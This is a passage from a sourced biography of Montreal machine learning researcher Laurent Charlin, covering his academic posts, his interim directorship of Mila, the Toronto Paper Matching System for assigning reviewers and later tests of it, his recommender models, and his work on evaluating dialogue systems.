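# Laurent Charlin: career and research in machine learning

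## Education, academic posts and public role

Laurent Charlin is a machine learning researcher in Montreal. He is an associate professor at the business school HEC Montréal, a core academic member of the research institute Mila and the holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment funded by the Canadian government. Much of his work concerns recommender systems, programs that predict which items a person will want. Computer scientists are most likely to know this work through the Toronto Paper Matching System (TPMS), which he built with Richard Zemel and which conferences use to match submitted papers with suitable reviewers. He has also published on dialogue systems, optimization and continual learning, which means training a model on data that arrives and changes over time, without losing what it learned earlier. He was Mila's interim scientific director from 28 March to 2 September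 2025.

One bibliographic database lists at least 75 papers by him, under the name *Laurent Charlin*, from 2006 to 2025. It often counts a preprint and its published version separately, so the number of distinct works is somewhat lower.

### HEC Montréal, Mila and the CIFAR chairs

Charlin works in the Department of Decision Sciences at HEC Montréal, the business school of the Université de Montréal. He also has a title in the university's Department of Computer Science and Operations Research, but sources differ on what it is. CIFAR's profile lists him as an adjunct professor there, and his own website lists him as "adjunct in CS by courtesy", while Mila's profile lists him as an associate professor in both places. The difference probably comes from translation, because in Quebec a *professeur associé* is an adjunct and an associate professor is a *professeur agrégé*, so adjunct is the safer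 reading.

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a non-profit research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, a Université de Montréal professor and winner of the Turing Award in computer science. Professors such as Charlin belong to Mila while keeping their university posts. According to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, Mila was founded in 1993 and grew into a joint initiative of several Quebec institutions, including the Université de Montréal and McGill University. The federal government funds Mila and its two sister institutes, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton, through its Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. In its notice of 2 September 2025, Mila (2025) counted over 1,500 researchers and called itself the world's largest academic centre for deep learning, which is machine learning that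 uses neural networks with many layers.

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs belong to the same national strategy. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, appoints the chair holders, who work through one of the three institutes. A chair provides long-term funding for a research programme and for training students, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. The chairs are renewable and were created partly to keep researchers in Canada. CIFAR created six more in October 2026, including one for a colleague of Charlin's, according to HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026).

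### From Waterloo to Montreal

Charlin took his master's degree in computer science at the University of Waterloo, where Pascal Poupart advised him. His thesis, from December 2006, was on planning when an agent cannot observe everything about its surroundings. The standard model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes the state of the world with some probability and the agent then receives an observation that gives partial information about the new state. The agent has to choose its actions based on what it has seen so far, and the number of possible histories grows very fast. People handle long tasks by breaking them into smaller ones, such as shopping and then chopping to cook dinner, and a program can do the same if it is given the breakdown. Charlin's thesis was about getting the program to discover this hierarchy itself.

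The work led to a paper with Poupart and Romy Shioda at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A second paper, with Marc Toussaint and Poupart, was runner-up for the best paper award at the 2008 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Charlin published little on this kind of planning afterwards, but he remained interested in decisions under incomplete information.

Charlin moved to the University of Toronto for his doctorate, where Zemel and Craig Boutilier jointly supervised him. Boutilier had also supervised Poupart's doctorate. On the page *Craig Boutilier's Current and Recent Students*, Boutilier describes Charlin's doctoral work as learning methods for matching problems in which the program knows only some of people's preferences, with recommender systems as an application. Charlin's thesis was *Supervised and Active Learning for Recommender Systems* (2015). In supervised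 learning, a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. In active learning, it also selects which answers to collect next, which is useful when each answer takes somebody's time.

Boutilier's page gives 2014 as the year Charlin completed his PhD, but the bibliographic record of the thesis gives 2015. Boutilier was writing when Charlin was already a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, so 2014 is probably when he finished and 2015 when the thesis was catalogued. CIFAR's profile lists scholarships that helped fund his doctorate: an Ontario graduate scholarship for 2008–2009, a federal Alexander Graham Bell scholarship for 2009–2011 and two University of Toronto awards in 2012.

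Charlin then held two postdoctoral positions. The first, with David Blei at Princeton and then Columbia, produced a series of statistical models for recommendation. The second was with Joelle Pineau at McGill University, where he started publishing on dialogue systems. His website gives no dates for either position. His first paper with Blei appeared in 2014 and his first with Pineau in 2015, but these dates are only a rough guide because papers tend to come out after a position has ended.

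Charlin probably joined HEC Montréal in 2017 as an assistant professor. HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila’s interim scientific director* (2025) calls him an associate professor in the department "since 2017", but HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin to head a Canada CIFAR Chair in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) still calls him an assistant professor, the rank below. The 2025 notice seems to have combined his rank in 2025 with his starting date. He also joined Mila's Scientific Council in 2017, which is consistent with that starting date.

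Charlin was promoted to associate professor between April 2019, the date of the chair notice, and August 2023, when he last updated his website and listed the assistant professorship as a past post. The promotion may have come early in that period, because an undated biography, NEXT Canada's *Laurent Charlin*, gives the higher rank but repeats the 2019 notice's figures almost word for word. This is weak evidence, since people reuse old biographies for years. He is still an associate professor, according to HEC Montréal's *Faculty list of Department of Decision Sciences* and the school's podcast in April 2026.

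Charlin's work at a business school looks rather different from his machine learning conference papers. Of the eight recent journal articles on his HEC Montréal faculty profile, *Laurent Charlin*, four are about road traffic, three on controlling traffic signals and one on predicting travel times. Others forecast electricity prices in Ontario, model the treatment of drinking water and examine toxic comments in online marketing. The traffic-signal work was also the subject of François-Xavier Devailly's doctorate, which he finished in 2023 under the supervision of Charlin and Denis Larocque.

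For about the same five years, the profile lists two doctoral dissertations, seven master's theses and 28 shorter master's projects under his supervision. Many of the projects start from a real problem at an organization. Lorrie Herbault predicted emergency admissions at a Montreal university hospital. Alexandre Istrate compared methods for processing the comments people left on their 2021 census forms, and Jérémi DeBlois-Beaucage built recommendations for the sports retailer Decathlon. The current list of his students at Mila includes people from Université de Montréal, McGill, Concordia and Université Laval as well as HEC.

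### The chair and its three aims

CIFAR announced Charlin's chair on 8 April 2019, as one of six new ones, with funding for five years. It was the second such chair at HEC Montréal. Jian Tang, who published a paper on social recommendation with Charlin in 2019, had received the first in December 2018. Charlin told the school that the chair would give him "even more research freedom" and called it a sign of the value people placed on AI research in Canada and Montreal.

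The overall subject was personalized machine learning, meaning systems that adapt to each user's tastes. HEC Montréal's 2019 notice listed three areas that Charlin planned to study in more depth.

1. Lifelong machine learning, with models that take account of how a user's tastes change and can predict future preferences.
2. Interactive recommender systems.
3. Models that optimize recommendations, particularly sequences of them.

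The first of these is hard because a lifelong learner has to take in new information while keeping older knowledge that is still good. A recommender that learned from a person's habits three years ago will recommend what suited them then. Retraining it only on recent behaviour would update it, but the model can then lose what it knew about older tastes, such as a liking for jazz that the user happened not to indulge this month.

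The notice does not elaborate on the second aim. An interactive system generally gets some of its information from an exchange with the user, by asking a question or letting the user correct it, whereas an ordinary recommender only records what people click. Charlin had already worked on related topics, in his doctoral research on active learning and in a 2018 paper on recommending through conversation.

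Most recommenders score each item separately and show the ones with the highest scores. This works for a single suggestion but can work badly for a playlist or a series of courses, where the value of the third item depends on the first two. Five excellent introductions to statistics, for example, make a poor curriculum. The system has to evaluate the sequence as a whole, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. With 1,000 items, there are nearly a billion ordered lists of three.

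The first aim had the clearest influence on his later publications. By August 2023 his website named continual learning as the notable example of his recent work on methods, and CIFAR's profile lists it ahead of every application. But this work became less connected to personal taste. Several of the continual learning papers from these years have nothing to do with recommendation, and one is about teaching a model to recognize new classes of sound. A chair of this kind allows such a shift, but it makes the 2019 aims a poor summary of his work in the years that followed.

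CIFAR renewed the chair in 2024, when the first five years ran out.

### Interim scientific director of Mila

On 28 March 2025, Mila (2025) announced that Bengio was stepping down as scientific director and that Charlin would take over the same day on an interim basis. Bengio took the new position of Founder and Scientific Advisor. He said in the notice that in recent months he had taken up research and other activities on AI safety, which needed a great deal of time and which he found "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of the director's job. He stayed at Mila and kept his professorship, his students, his CIFAR chair and his seat on Mila's Scientific Council.

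Mila's board of directors appointed Charlin to the interim post on the recommendation of a selection committee. He had sat on the Scientific Council for about eight years and had published with Bengio, including work on generating dialogue.

Charlin shared the leadership of Mila with Valérie Pisano, its president and chief executive throughout his term, and with associate scientific co-directors. Mila later described the permanent scientific director's duties as chairing the Scientific Council and setting the strategic direction of research. Charlin's interim role, as announced in March, was narrower. He was to work with the co-directors, the council, the faculty, the executive team and the board "to continue organizing the Institute's research activities" until a permanent director arrived. Neither Mila notice mentions a new programme or a change of course under him, which is unsurprising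 because the search for his successor began on the day he started.

In HEC Montréal's notice, Charlin said he was honoured to succeed Bengio, whom he called one of the most eminent scientists of our time, and hoped to continue his work "in a rallying manner". He added that he had been with Mila since its creation. He presumably meant the institute in its present form, since BetaKit dates its founding to 1993, some 13 years before his master's thesis. Bengio said the same month that Mila had been central to his life for "nearly 10 years", which supports this reading.

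The board gave the search to a committee of seven, which was to look first among Mila's own faculty and go outside only if necessary. On 2 September 2025 Mila announced that it had chosen Hugo Larochelle, who took office that day. Larochelle had led Google's AI research laboratory in Montreal and was an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal. Bengio had supervised his doctorate. Charlin had written two papers with him, one on recommendation in 2014, also with Zemel, and one on text generation in 2020.

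Charlin's interim term lasted a little over five months. Mila and HEC Montréal both announced his appointment on 28 March, and Mila made it effective immediately. BetaKit's report of Larochelle's appointment mistakenly gives Charlin's start as May, which would make the term about four months or less.

### Teaching and public statements

According to his Mila profile, Charlin has given online courses, introductory talks and media interviews to improve AI literacy. He has also been academic technical lead of Next AI – Montréal, part of NEXT Canada, which trains entrepreneurs. Few quotations survive from his work explaining AI to people outside his field.

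As a student, Charlin discussed online dating as a machine learning problem in University of Toronto Magazine's *Computer Says No*. A dating site cannot expect its users to evaluate every candidate, or even to answer many questions. As he put it, "Even the most popular person in Toronto can't go on 10 dates a night". His group was building a system that would ask a few questions, learn from the answers and propose matches that suited both sides. The magazine reported that initial experiments were promising, though the dating version was still unreleased. Seven or eight academic conferences were already using a related version to assign papers to reviewers.

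His point has held up well. A recommender solves the wrong problem if it ignores how little time people have or sends everyone to the same popular person. That remark is about design, however, and his comments in the two HEC notices are about his career and about research in Montreal. He does not say in any of them where he thinks AI is heading.

Charlin was a guest on HEC Montréal's *#GénérationIA* (2026), a French-language podcast on how generative AI is changing university students' work. The school's working groups on generative AI support the podcast. Its subjects in the winter of 2026 included exams, automatic summaries, job hunting, the technology's environmental impact and the use of chatbots for emotional support. The final episode, *L'École en 2031* (2026), came out on 13 April. It brought back the season's guests, in their original order, to say how they imagined the place of generative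 AI at the university in five years' time. Charlin is listed first, so he presumably opened the season as well. The episode description refers to the group's hopes, warnings and unknowns without attributing any of them to a particular guest.

Charlin's website, his profiles at HEC Montréal, Mila and CIFAR, and the notices of his appointments contain no statement by him on the risks or regulation of AI, and they mention no open letter that he signed. He took over Bengio's administrative duties for five months after Bengio left the job to work on AI safety. Bengio has warned that autonomous AI agents could pose "catastrophic" risks if people develop them irresponsibly, and has founded a research organization, LawZero, in response. Charlin's five months in the job don't show whether he shares these views.

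## Matching reviewers to papers and recommending items

Recommender systems usually have very incomplete data, since nobody has rated every film or read every paper. Collaborative filtering can fill the gaps using other people's preferences. If two users agreed about most of the films they both saw, the system predicts that each will like what the other liked. A content-based system uses features of the items themselves, such as the words in a paper. Many systems combine both methods.

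During his doctorate, Charlin worked with Zemel and Boutilier on assigning reviewers to conference papers. Each paper needs a certain number of reviewers and each reviewer will take only so many papers, so giving a reviewer one paper may leave that reviewer unavailable for another. A well-known expert could easily be the best choice for fifty submissions but have time for only six. An ordinary recommender doesn't have these limits, so it can treat each user separately. A streaming service can recommend the same film to a million people if it suits them all.

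### How the Toronto Paper Matching System works

TPMS began as a practical way to assign papers to reviewers. Zemel was co-program chair of NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2010, when large machine learning conferences were receiving more than a thousand papers and had a couple of days to assign them. Reviewers could bid on papers they wanted, but few people will read a thousand abstracts. Charlin and Zemel (2013) point out in *The Toronto Paper Matching System* that reviewers who search for keywords instead add noise to the process. They also hoped that software would find suitable reviewers outside the usual cliques.

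TPMS first collects each reviewer's publications, which it can do before the submission deadline. Reviewers upload PDFs or give a link for TPMS to search. It then joins the papers into one long document, the reviewer's archive.

It then scores every reviewer against every submission by asking, roughly, how likely the reviewer would be to write the words in that submission. The score of reviewer $r$ for paper $p$ is a sum over the words $w$ in the paper:

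$$s_{rp} = \sum_{w \in p} \log f_r(w), \qquad f_r(w) = \frac{N_r}{N_r+\mu}\cdot\frac{n_r(w)}{N_r} + \frac{\mu}{N_r+\mu}\cdot\frac{n(w)}{N}$$

Here $n_r(w)$ is how often the word $w$ occurs in the reviewer's archive and $N_r$ is the archive's length, while $n(w)$ and $N$ are the same counts for the whole collection. Without the second term, a single word the reviewer has never used would have probability zero and push the score to minus infinity. The constant $\mu$ sets how much weight the general word frequencies get. Charlin and Zemel also tried comparing topics instead of words, using a statistical model that describes each document as a mixture of 30 topics. The two methods ranked reviewers very similarly.

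Reviewers can then rate their own expertise on some of the submissions. In the NIPS data, the scale ran from 0 (outside my expertise) to 3 (very qualified). Unlike bids, these ratings record what reviewers know, not what they would like to read. TPMS uses them to predict the missing ratings. On the 2010 data, its predictions were slightly better than guessing the same number every time, with a typical error of 0.94 points compared with 1.05.

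Finally, a program chooses the assignment. Let $x_{rp}$ be 1 if reviewer $r$ gets paper $p$ and 0 otherwise. The program solves

$$\max_x \sum_{r,p} s_{rp}\,x_{rp} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r x_{rp} = R \ \text{ for every paper}, \quad \sum_p x_{rp} \le P \ \text{ for every reviewer}$$

where $R$ is the number of reviewers each paper needs and $P$ is the most papers a reviewer can take. To rule out a conflict of interest, the organizers fix that pair's $x_{rp}$ at 0.

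An invented example shows why the program has to optimize over all the pairs together. Reviewer A scores 0.9 on paper 1 and 0.8 on paper 2, reviewer B scores 0.8 and 0.3, and each can take one paper. Assigning the highest score first gives paper 1 to A and leaves B with paper 2, for a total of 1.2. The best assignment gives paper 2 to A and paper 1 to B, for a total of 1.6, because A's score falls by only 0.1 while B's rises by 0.5.

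Problems with yes-or-no variables can take a computer impractically long to solve. This one doesn't, because allowing fractional assignments makes it much easier, and the structure of its constraints ensures that there is still an optimal solution in whole numbers.

In *A Framework for Optimizing Paper Matching* (2012, presented in 2011), Charlin, Zemel and Boutilier tested the approach on 1,250 submissions to NIPS 2010. Each paper needed one of 48 area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee the others. With every known rating available, the best possible assignment had a total score of 3053, or about 2.4 points per paper. Assignments based on the text alone totalled 2247, compared with 1262 when all pairs were treated as equal. Using the text therefore closed slightly more than half of the gap without asking the area chairs for any ratings. With fewer than 30 ratings per area chair, a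 simple regression raised the total above 2500, an average of more than 2 per paper, which is the level for "qualified to review".

These totals may be unreliable because the experiment counted every unrated pair as a 1, and because the conference had used the text score to decide which ratings to collect, which probably favoured the text method. That bias can't fully explain the method's good results, though, since it also did well on data from 2009, when the program chairs had rated every pair themselves.

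The same paper tested a penalty for uneven workloads. The strongest penalty cut the variance in papers per area chair from 4.62 to 0.33 and lowered the total score by only about 2%, which seems worthwhile for most conferences.

### Choosing which ratings to request

When reviewers will rate only a few papers, the standard active learning approach is to request the ratings whose predictions are most uncertain. Charlin, Zemel and Boutilier (2012), in *Active Learning for Matching Problems*, argue that this wastes questions. It may be unclear whether a reviewer's suitability for a paper is 0 or 1, but if several available reviewers are clearly 3s, the answer won't change the assignment.

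Their simplest alternative is to compute the best assignment from the current predictions and ask for ratings of the pairs in it. A high rating confirms a match, and a low one shows that the paper needs another reviewer. The weakness is that this considers only one assignment, and slightly different predictions might have produced another.

The better methods take this uncertainty into account. The model gives a range of plausible values for each missing score. The program draws a value from each range, solves the assignment problem, and repeats this 50 times. If a pair appears in 20 of the 50 solutions, it has about a 40% chance of belonging to the best assignment. One method selects pairs to ask about by multiplying this chance by the predicted score and taking the highest results. The other selects pairs with a chance near 50%, since their place in the assignment is most uncertain.

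Charlin and colleagues simulated the questioning on existing ratings from NIPS 2010, from 300 people who rated ten jokes, and from 250 users of a dating site. Asking about the most uncertain scores only occasionally beat asking at random. The methods that considered the assignment beat random questioning on all three datasets, and the two that used repeated sampling usually did best. Better matches did not come with more accurate predictions of the ratings overall, which supports the argument that the two are different goals. The dating test was somewhat artificial because it counted only one side's preferences.

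### Adoption and current use

By 2013, ten machine learning and computer vision conferences had used TPMS, and Microsoft's conference software could call it directly. Charlin and Zemel doubted that it could continue as it was, because adapting it to each conference took a lot of time and its main worker was graduating and moving on.

In April 2019, HEC Montréal reported that dozens of major conferences had adopted the Toronto Paper Matching System (TPMS) in five years and that it had recommended papers to over 6,000 reviewers. According to CIFAR's profile of Charlin, more than 100 conferences have used it over ten years. The profile is undated but mentions the 2024 renewal of his chair.

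Conferences were still using TPMS in 2025 and 2026. Reviewers for the 2026 medical imaging conference MICCAI had to put at least two papers in their TPMS accounts, and MICCAI's *Login, Conflict Management, Publication Profile Update for Reviewers and Area Chairs* says the resulting profile will determine their assignments. The *Reviewer Guidelines* for WASPAA, a 2025 workshop on audio processing, also ask reviewers to update their TPMS information. *Access the Review System*, for the 2027 neural networks conference IJCNN, calls TPMS registration "essential" for reviewers, as IJCNN did in 2025.

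NeurIPS, where TPMS started, now relies on it less. In at least one 2026 track, the conference assigns papers to reviewers through OpenReview, a rival platform with its own matching models.

### Criticism and later tests

The most serious objection is to maximizing the total score. Suppose, in another invented case, that reviewer A scores 1.0 on paper 1 and 0.55 on paper 2, while B scores 0.55 and 0.2. The highest total, 1.2, comes from assigning paper 1 to A and paper 2 to B, who knows almost nothing about it. Swapping them lowers the total to 1.1 but gives two passable reviews. Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, note that a system that maximizes the total can concentrate unsuitable reviewers on a few submissions, and they point to newer algorithms that aim for a more balanced result.

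The 2011 paper had already described part of the problem, which is that load limits make very poor matches more likely. It suggested refusing any pair below a minimum score. This protects authors, but some reviewers may then get far fewer papers than others, and there may be no valid assignment.

A single score also doesn't show why a reviewer matches. *MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper that proposes a new optimization algorithm and tests it on a standard benchmark. An expert on the benchmark and an expert on optimization may both share a lot of vocabulary with the paper, but the optimization expert is better placed to judge its main contribution.

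One practical answer is to use TPMS alongside other evidence. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022) combines its scores with those of a second text-matching system, subject keywords and reviewers' bids. According to Microsoft's *Chair How-To*, organizers can set how much weight TPMS gets in an automatic assignment, or use its scores only to suggest reviewers.

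Stelmakh and colleagues tested the accuracy of these scores by asking 58 researchers to rate their expertise on papers they had recently read, which produced 477 ratings. They then measured how often each method put two papers in the wrong order for a researcher, counting large mistakes more heavily. A perfect method would score 0, and random ordering would score about 0.5. Given titles and abstracts, TPMS scored 0.28 and the best neural model, Specter+MFR, scored 0.24, a difference that could be due to chance. TPMS matched the neural model when given the full papers, which the neural model couldn't process.

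Newer specialized models have outperformed TPMS by a clearer margin. In *RATE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,055 expertise ratings on recent AI papers and combined them with the 2023 data. TPMS ordered 71.5% of pairs correctly, while their own model ordered 77.4% correctly. When human experts compared the two systems' top three reviewers for 100 papers, they preferred the new model's list in 42% of cases and the TPMS list in 8%, and rated the rest as ties. Yang and colleagues, from the same university group, later reported 77.8% for their own model and 70.0% for TPMS.

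In both papers, general-purpose language models got only about 60% when researchers simply asked them to score each pair. That figure may not mean much on its own, because the same models did slightly better than TPMS on the error scale that weights mistakes by size. Ties probably explain the difference. A model that gives round numbers will score many pairs equally, which the first measure counts as a failure and the second doesn't penalize.

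Language models did even worse in an astronomy test, though probably in part because of how it identified experts. In *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers*, Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues (2026) matched 435 telescope proposals to 379 reviewers. TF-IDF, a word-counting method that gives rare words more weight, put a known expert in its top 25 for 79.5% of proposals, against 51.5% for GPT-4o mini. The known expert was a member of the team that wrote the proposal, and people tend to repeat their own vocabulary, which probably helped TF-IDF. When the researchers used reviewers' own statements of expertise instead, the gap nearly disappeared (0.832 against 0.811 on a ranking score with a maximum of 1). GPT-4o mini was also a small model from 2024, well behind the best ones available in 2026.

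None of these studies ran TPMS itself. Its exact code isn't public, so Stelmakh and colleagues used an open-source TF-IDF substitute, and the two 2026 papers on AI reviewing also describe TPMS as TF-IDF. The 2013 paper gives a different formula, and the substitute leaves out the reviewer ratings. The results are good evidence that counting words is hard to beat by much, but weaker evidence of how well TPMS works at a real conference.

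### Recommendation models with David Blei

After his doctorate Charlin moved from a few dozen area chairs who answered questions to very large numbers of readers who only clicked. Charlin lists six papers with Blei on his website, published from 2014 to 2020. Several build on Poisson factorization, which Blei had developed for recommendation with Prem Gopalan and Jake Hofman. It models the number of times user $u$ clicks on item $i$ as

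$$y_{ui} \sim \text{Poisson}\Big(\sum_k \theta_{uk}\,\beta_{ik}\Big)$$

where $\theta_{uk}$ is how much the user cares about hidden theme $k$ and $\beta_{ik}$ is how strongly the item has it. None of these numbers can be negative. Nobody names the themes in advance, and the model works them out from who clicked on what. If a reader has weights of 2 for statistics and 0.1 for astronomy, and an article has 0.6 and 1, the expected number of clicks is 2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3. (These numbers are invented.)

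The Poisson form suits this data because almost every user has ignored almost every item. The zeros enter the calculation only through the sum of all the expected counts, which a computer can get by adding up the users' weights and the items' weights separately and then multiplying the totals. Computing time therefore grows with the number of clicks instead of the far larger number of possible user-item pairs.

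The basic model has no information about an article until somebody clicks on it. *Content-based recommendations with Poisson factorization* (2014), by Gopalan, Charlin and Blei, fixes this by using the same themes to explain the article's words. A new article's themes come from its text, and a separate correction for each article later adjusts them to fit the clicks, for instance when a statistics paper is popular with biologists. The model gave better recommendations than earlier methods, and it could process a dataset of over 43 million reader-article records from the preprint server arXiv within a day.

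*Dynamic Poisson Factorization* (2015), by Charlin, Rajesh Ranganath, James McInerney and Blei, lets the weights of both users and items change over time, whereas static models assume that tastes stay the same. Each period starts from the previous period's values, so the model can follow a researcher into a new field while retaining information about their earlier interests. On ten years of arXiv clicks, it predicted behaviour better than static models and earlier time-varying ones. Modelling changing tastes was later the first aim of Charlin's 2019 chair.

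A third flaw concerns what a missing click means. The user may have disliked the item or may never have seen it, and many models treat both as mild dislike. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2016), with Dawen Liang, McInerney and Blei, adds a hidden yes-or-no variable for whether the user saw the item:

$$a_{ui} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\mu_{ui}), \qquad y_{ui} = 0 \ \text{ if } a_{ui} = 0$$

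If $a_{ui}$ is 1, the click depends on the user's taste as usual, but through a normal distribution instead of a Poisson. So when a jazz lover hasn't played a jazz album, the model infers that she probably hasn't come across it and doesn't lower its estimate of her taste for jazz. The chance of exposure can also depend on other information, such as how far away a restaurant is. The method beat existing ones on four datasets of songs, scientific papers and places people visited.

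*Causal Inference for Recommender Systems* (2020), by Yixin Wang, Liang, Charlin and Blei, addresses a related bias in ratings. People choose what to watch, and whatever affects their choice often affects their rating too. Horror fans give most of the ratings for horror films, so a system that takes those ratings at face value will overestimate how much everybody else would like the films. The paper tries to predict the rating a user would give if made to watch the film.

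Its method first uses a model such as Poisson factorization to learn which items each user tends to choose. The model's output stands in for the hidden causes of those choices, and a second model then predicts ratings with that stand-in as an extra input. On simulated and real data, this improved recommendations and made them more robust to hidden causes. But the stand-in works only under strong assumptions. It can't capture a cause that affects only one film, and statisticians including Alexander D'Amour have shown that similar methods can fail to identify the true effect even when the causes are shared.

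These models are now mostly of historical interest. Large services generally use neural networks, often one to pick a few hundred candidates from a huge catalogue and another to rank them. Many newer systems process a user's history as a sequence, using the same type of network as language models, and Charlin has since worked on recommendations that users can steer with text. But multiplying a user's numbers by an item's numbers is still a common way to find candidates, and missing clicks are still ambiguous.

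### Recommending programmes on Tou.tv

Charlin also worked on recommendation with the public broadcaster Radio-Canada, which gave him anonymous viewing histories from its streaming service, Tou.tv. According to IVADO's *Customize recommendation systems* (2019), the histories showed what people watched and for how long, which hinted at whether they liked it. The algorithm was plain collaborative filtering, which found users with similar histories and recommended shows they had enjoyed that the target user hadn't watched.

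Such a system could keep each viewer in a bubble, which would go against a public broadcaster's mission. The proposed remedy was to mix in some random programmes. If a viewer watched one, it would enter their history and influence later recommendations. Given the work with Blei, random picks have a second advantage, because they show how people respond to programmes that neither they nor the algorithm selected. But most random programmes will suit a viewer less well, which works against Radio-Canada's aim of increasing the time people spent on Tou.tv. IVADO's account gives no results, so it doesn't show how many random programmes viewers would tolerate.

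## Dialogue, continual learning and learned optimization

At McGill with Pineau, Charlin moved from recommendation to dialogue systems, programs that hold a conversation. CIFAR describes several of his papers in this area as highly cited. One is about how to evaluate the quality of a chatbot's replies.

### Scoring a chatbot's replies

A program that books flights can be judged by whether the user gets the right ticket, but a chatbot that only makes conversation has no such test. Paying people to rate every new version is slow and expensive. By 2016 many researchers were instead using automatic scores from machine translation, which compare the program's reply with a reference, the reply a person gave at that point in the conversation.

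The best-known score, BLEU, checks how many of the reply's words, and of its runs of two, three or four words, also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta_n \log P_n\Big)$$

Here $P_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs that match, the weights $\beta_n$ are usually equal, and $b$ lowers the score of replies that are too short. If any share is zero, the whole score is zero, unless the software adds a small correction. METEOR also counts synonyms and other forms of a word as matches, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both replies contain in the same order. Other scores turn each word into a list of numbers, so that words of similar meaning have similar lists, and compare the lists.

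Word matching is a reasonable way to evaluate translations, because two good translations of a sentence usually share many words, but two good replies in a dialogue may share none. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a movie. The real reply was a refusal and a wish to do something active. A program that agrees and mentions a new film has replied just as sensibly, but its BLEU score is 0. Chia-Wei Liu, Ryan Lowe, Iulian Serban and Michael Noseworthy contributed equally to the paper, and Charlin and Pineau were the other two authors.

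The researchers asked 25 computer science volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5 for 20 Twitter conversations and 20 from a chat channel for help with the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies, with one picked at random, three from different models and one written by a person. After dropping two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest, the team calculated the correlation between each score's ranking of the replies and the human ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation.

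| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation with the volunteers' ratings on Ubuntu. The volunteers agreed closely with one another, so differences in taste don't explain this result.

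Even the Twitter figures probably overstate how well BLEU matches human ratings. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score meaningfully above zero, so most of BLEU-4's correlation came from the small correction. Removing punctuation and very common words, which hardly changes what a reply means, cut BLEU-2's correlation from 0.36 to 0.20.

The word-vector scores still differed clearly between models. On Ubuntu, one model averaged 0.58 and another 0.13, a difference that a researcher could easily have published as progress. Liu and colleagues concluded that researchers should check a score against human judgement on each new task before using it there.

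Their check was small and used a single reference for each conversation. They accepted that BLEU might do better in narrow tasks, where there are fewer ways to say the right thing. They offered no replacement but suggested training a model to predict human ratings. Later that year, *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) repeated the criticism and examined another test, in which a model picks the real next reply from a list. Researchers now often ask a large language model to grade replies, which is fairly close to the 2016 suggestion, but such a grader also needs to be checked against human judgments.

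### A dialogue model and conversations about films

The same McGill group worked with Yoshua Bengio's group on a model meant to give more substantive replies. Neural networks of the time often gave replies like "i know!!!". In *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016) attributed this to the networks making random choices one word at a time, with nothing to determine what the reply as a whole was about. Their model, VHRED, first draws a list of random numbers from a distribution that depends on the conversation so far. It then uses those numbers as an extra input when writing the whole reply, so they can represent its topic or mood.

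Since the automatic scores were unreliable, the team had people compare replies to Twitter conversations. In long conversations, people preferred VHRED to a standard LSTM network by 41.9% to 36.8%, and the rest were ties. In short ones, they preferred the LSTM by 42.5% to 32.3%. In both cases, VHRED beat an otherwise similar model without the random numbers, which is decent evidence that the numbers helped. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2017, and large language models have since replaced all these designs.

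*Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations* (2018), by Li, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues including Charlin and Chris Pal, introduced ReDial, a dataset of 10,006 conversations about films. The researchers paid online workers to chat in pairs, with one describing their tastes and the other suggesting films. Each conversation had to mention at least four films, and the workers tagged every title and recorded whether the person seeking advice had seen and liked it.

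The team also built a recommender that estimated from the chat which films the person liked, predicted their ratings for other films and inserted titles into its replies. Ten people ranked its replies against the real replies and those of an older model, with ties allowed. The real reply came first 349 times, the new model's 267 times and the older model's 223 times. But the recommender used only the films people had named, so it couldn't respond to a simple request for good science fiction. The team also didn't test it in a live conversation.

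Kostric and Balog (2026) report in *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* that ReDial is now the most widely used dataset of its kind, with over 600 citations. They re-tested seven systems and found that nearly half of the reported accuracy came from recommending films that the conversation had already mentioned. These repeats could count as correct because, in about 12% of test turns, the film marked as correct had already come up. The conversations are still useful, but most researchers kept counting those turns even after others had pointed out the problem, which makes many of the published accuracy figures unreliable.

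### Choosing which examples to replay

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Old and new tasks share these parameters, so training on new data can overwrite what the old tasks needed. For example, a network that learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on ships and trucks may soon label cats as trucks. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, was the main technical obstacle to the lifelong learning that Charlin proposed for his 2019 chair.

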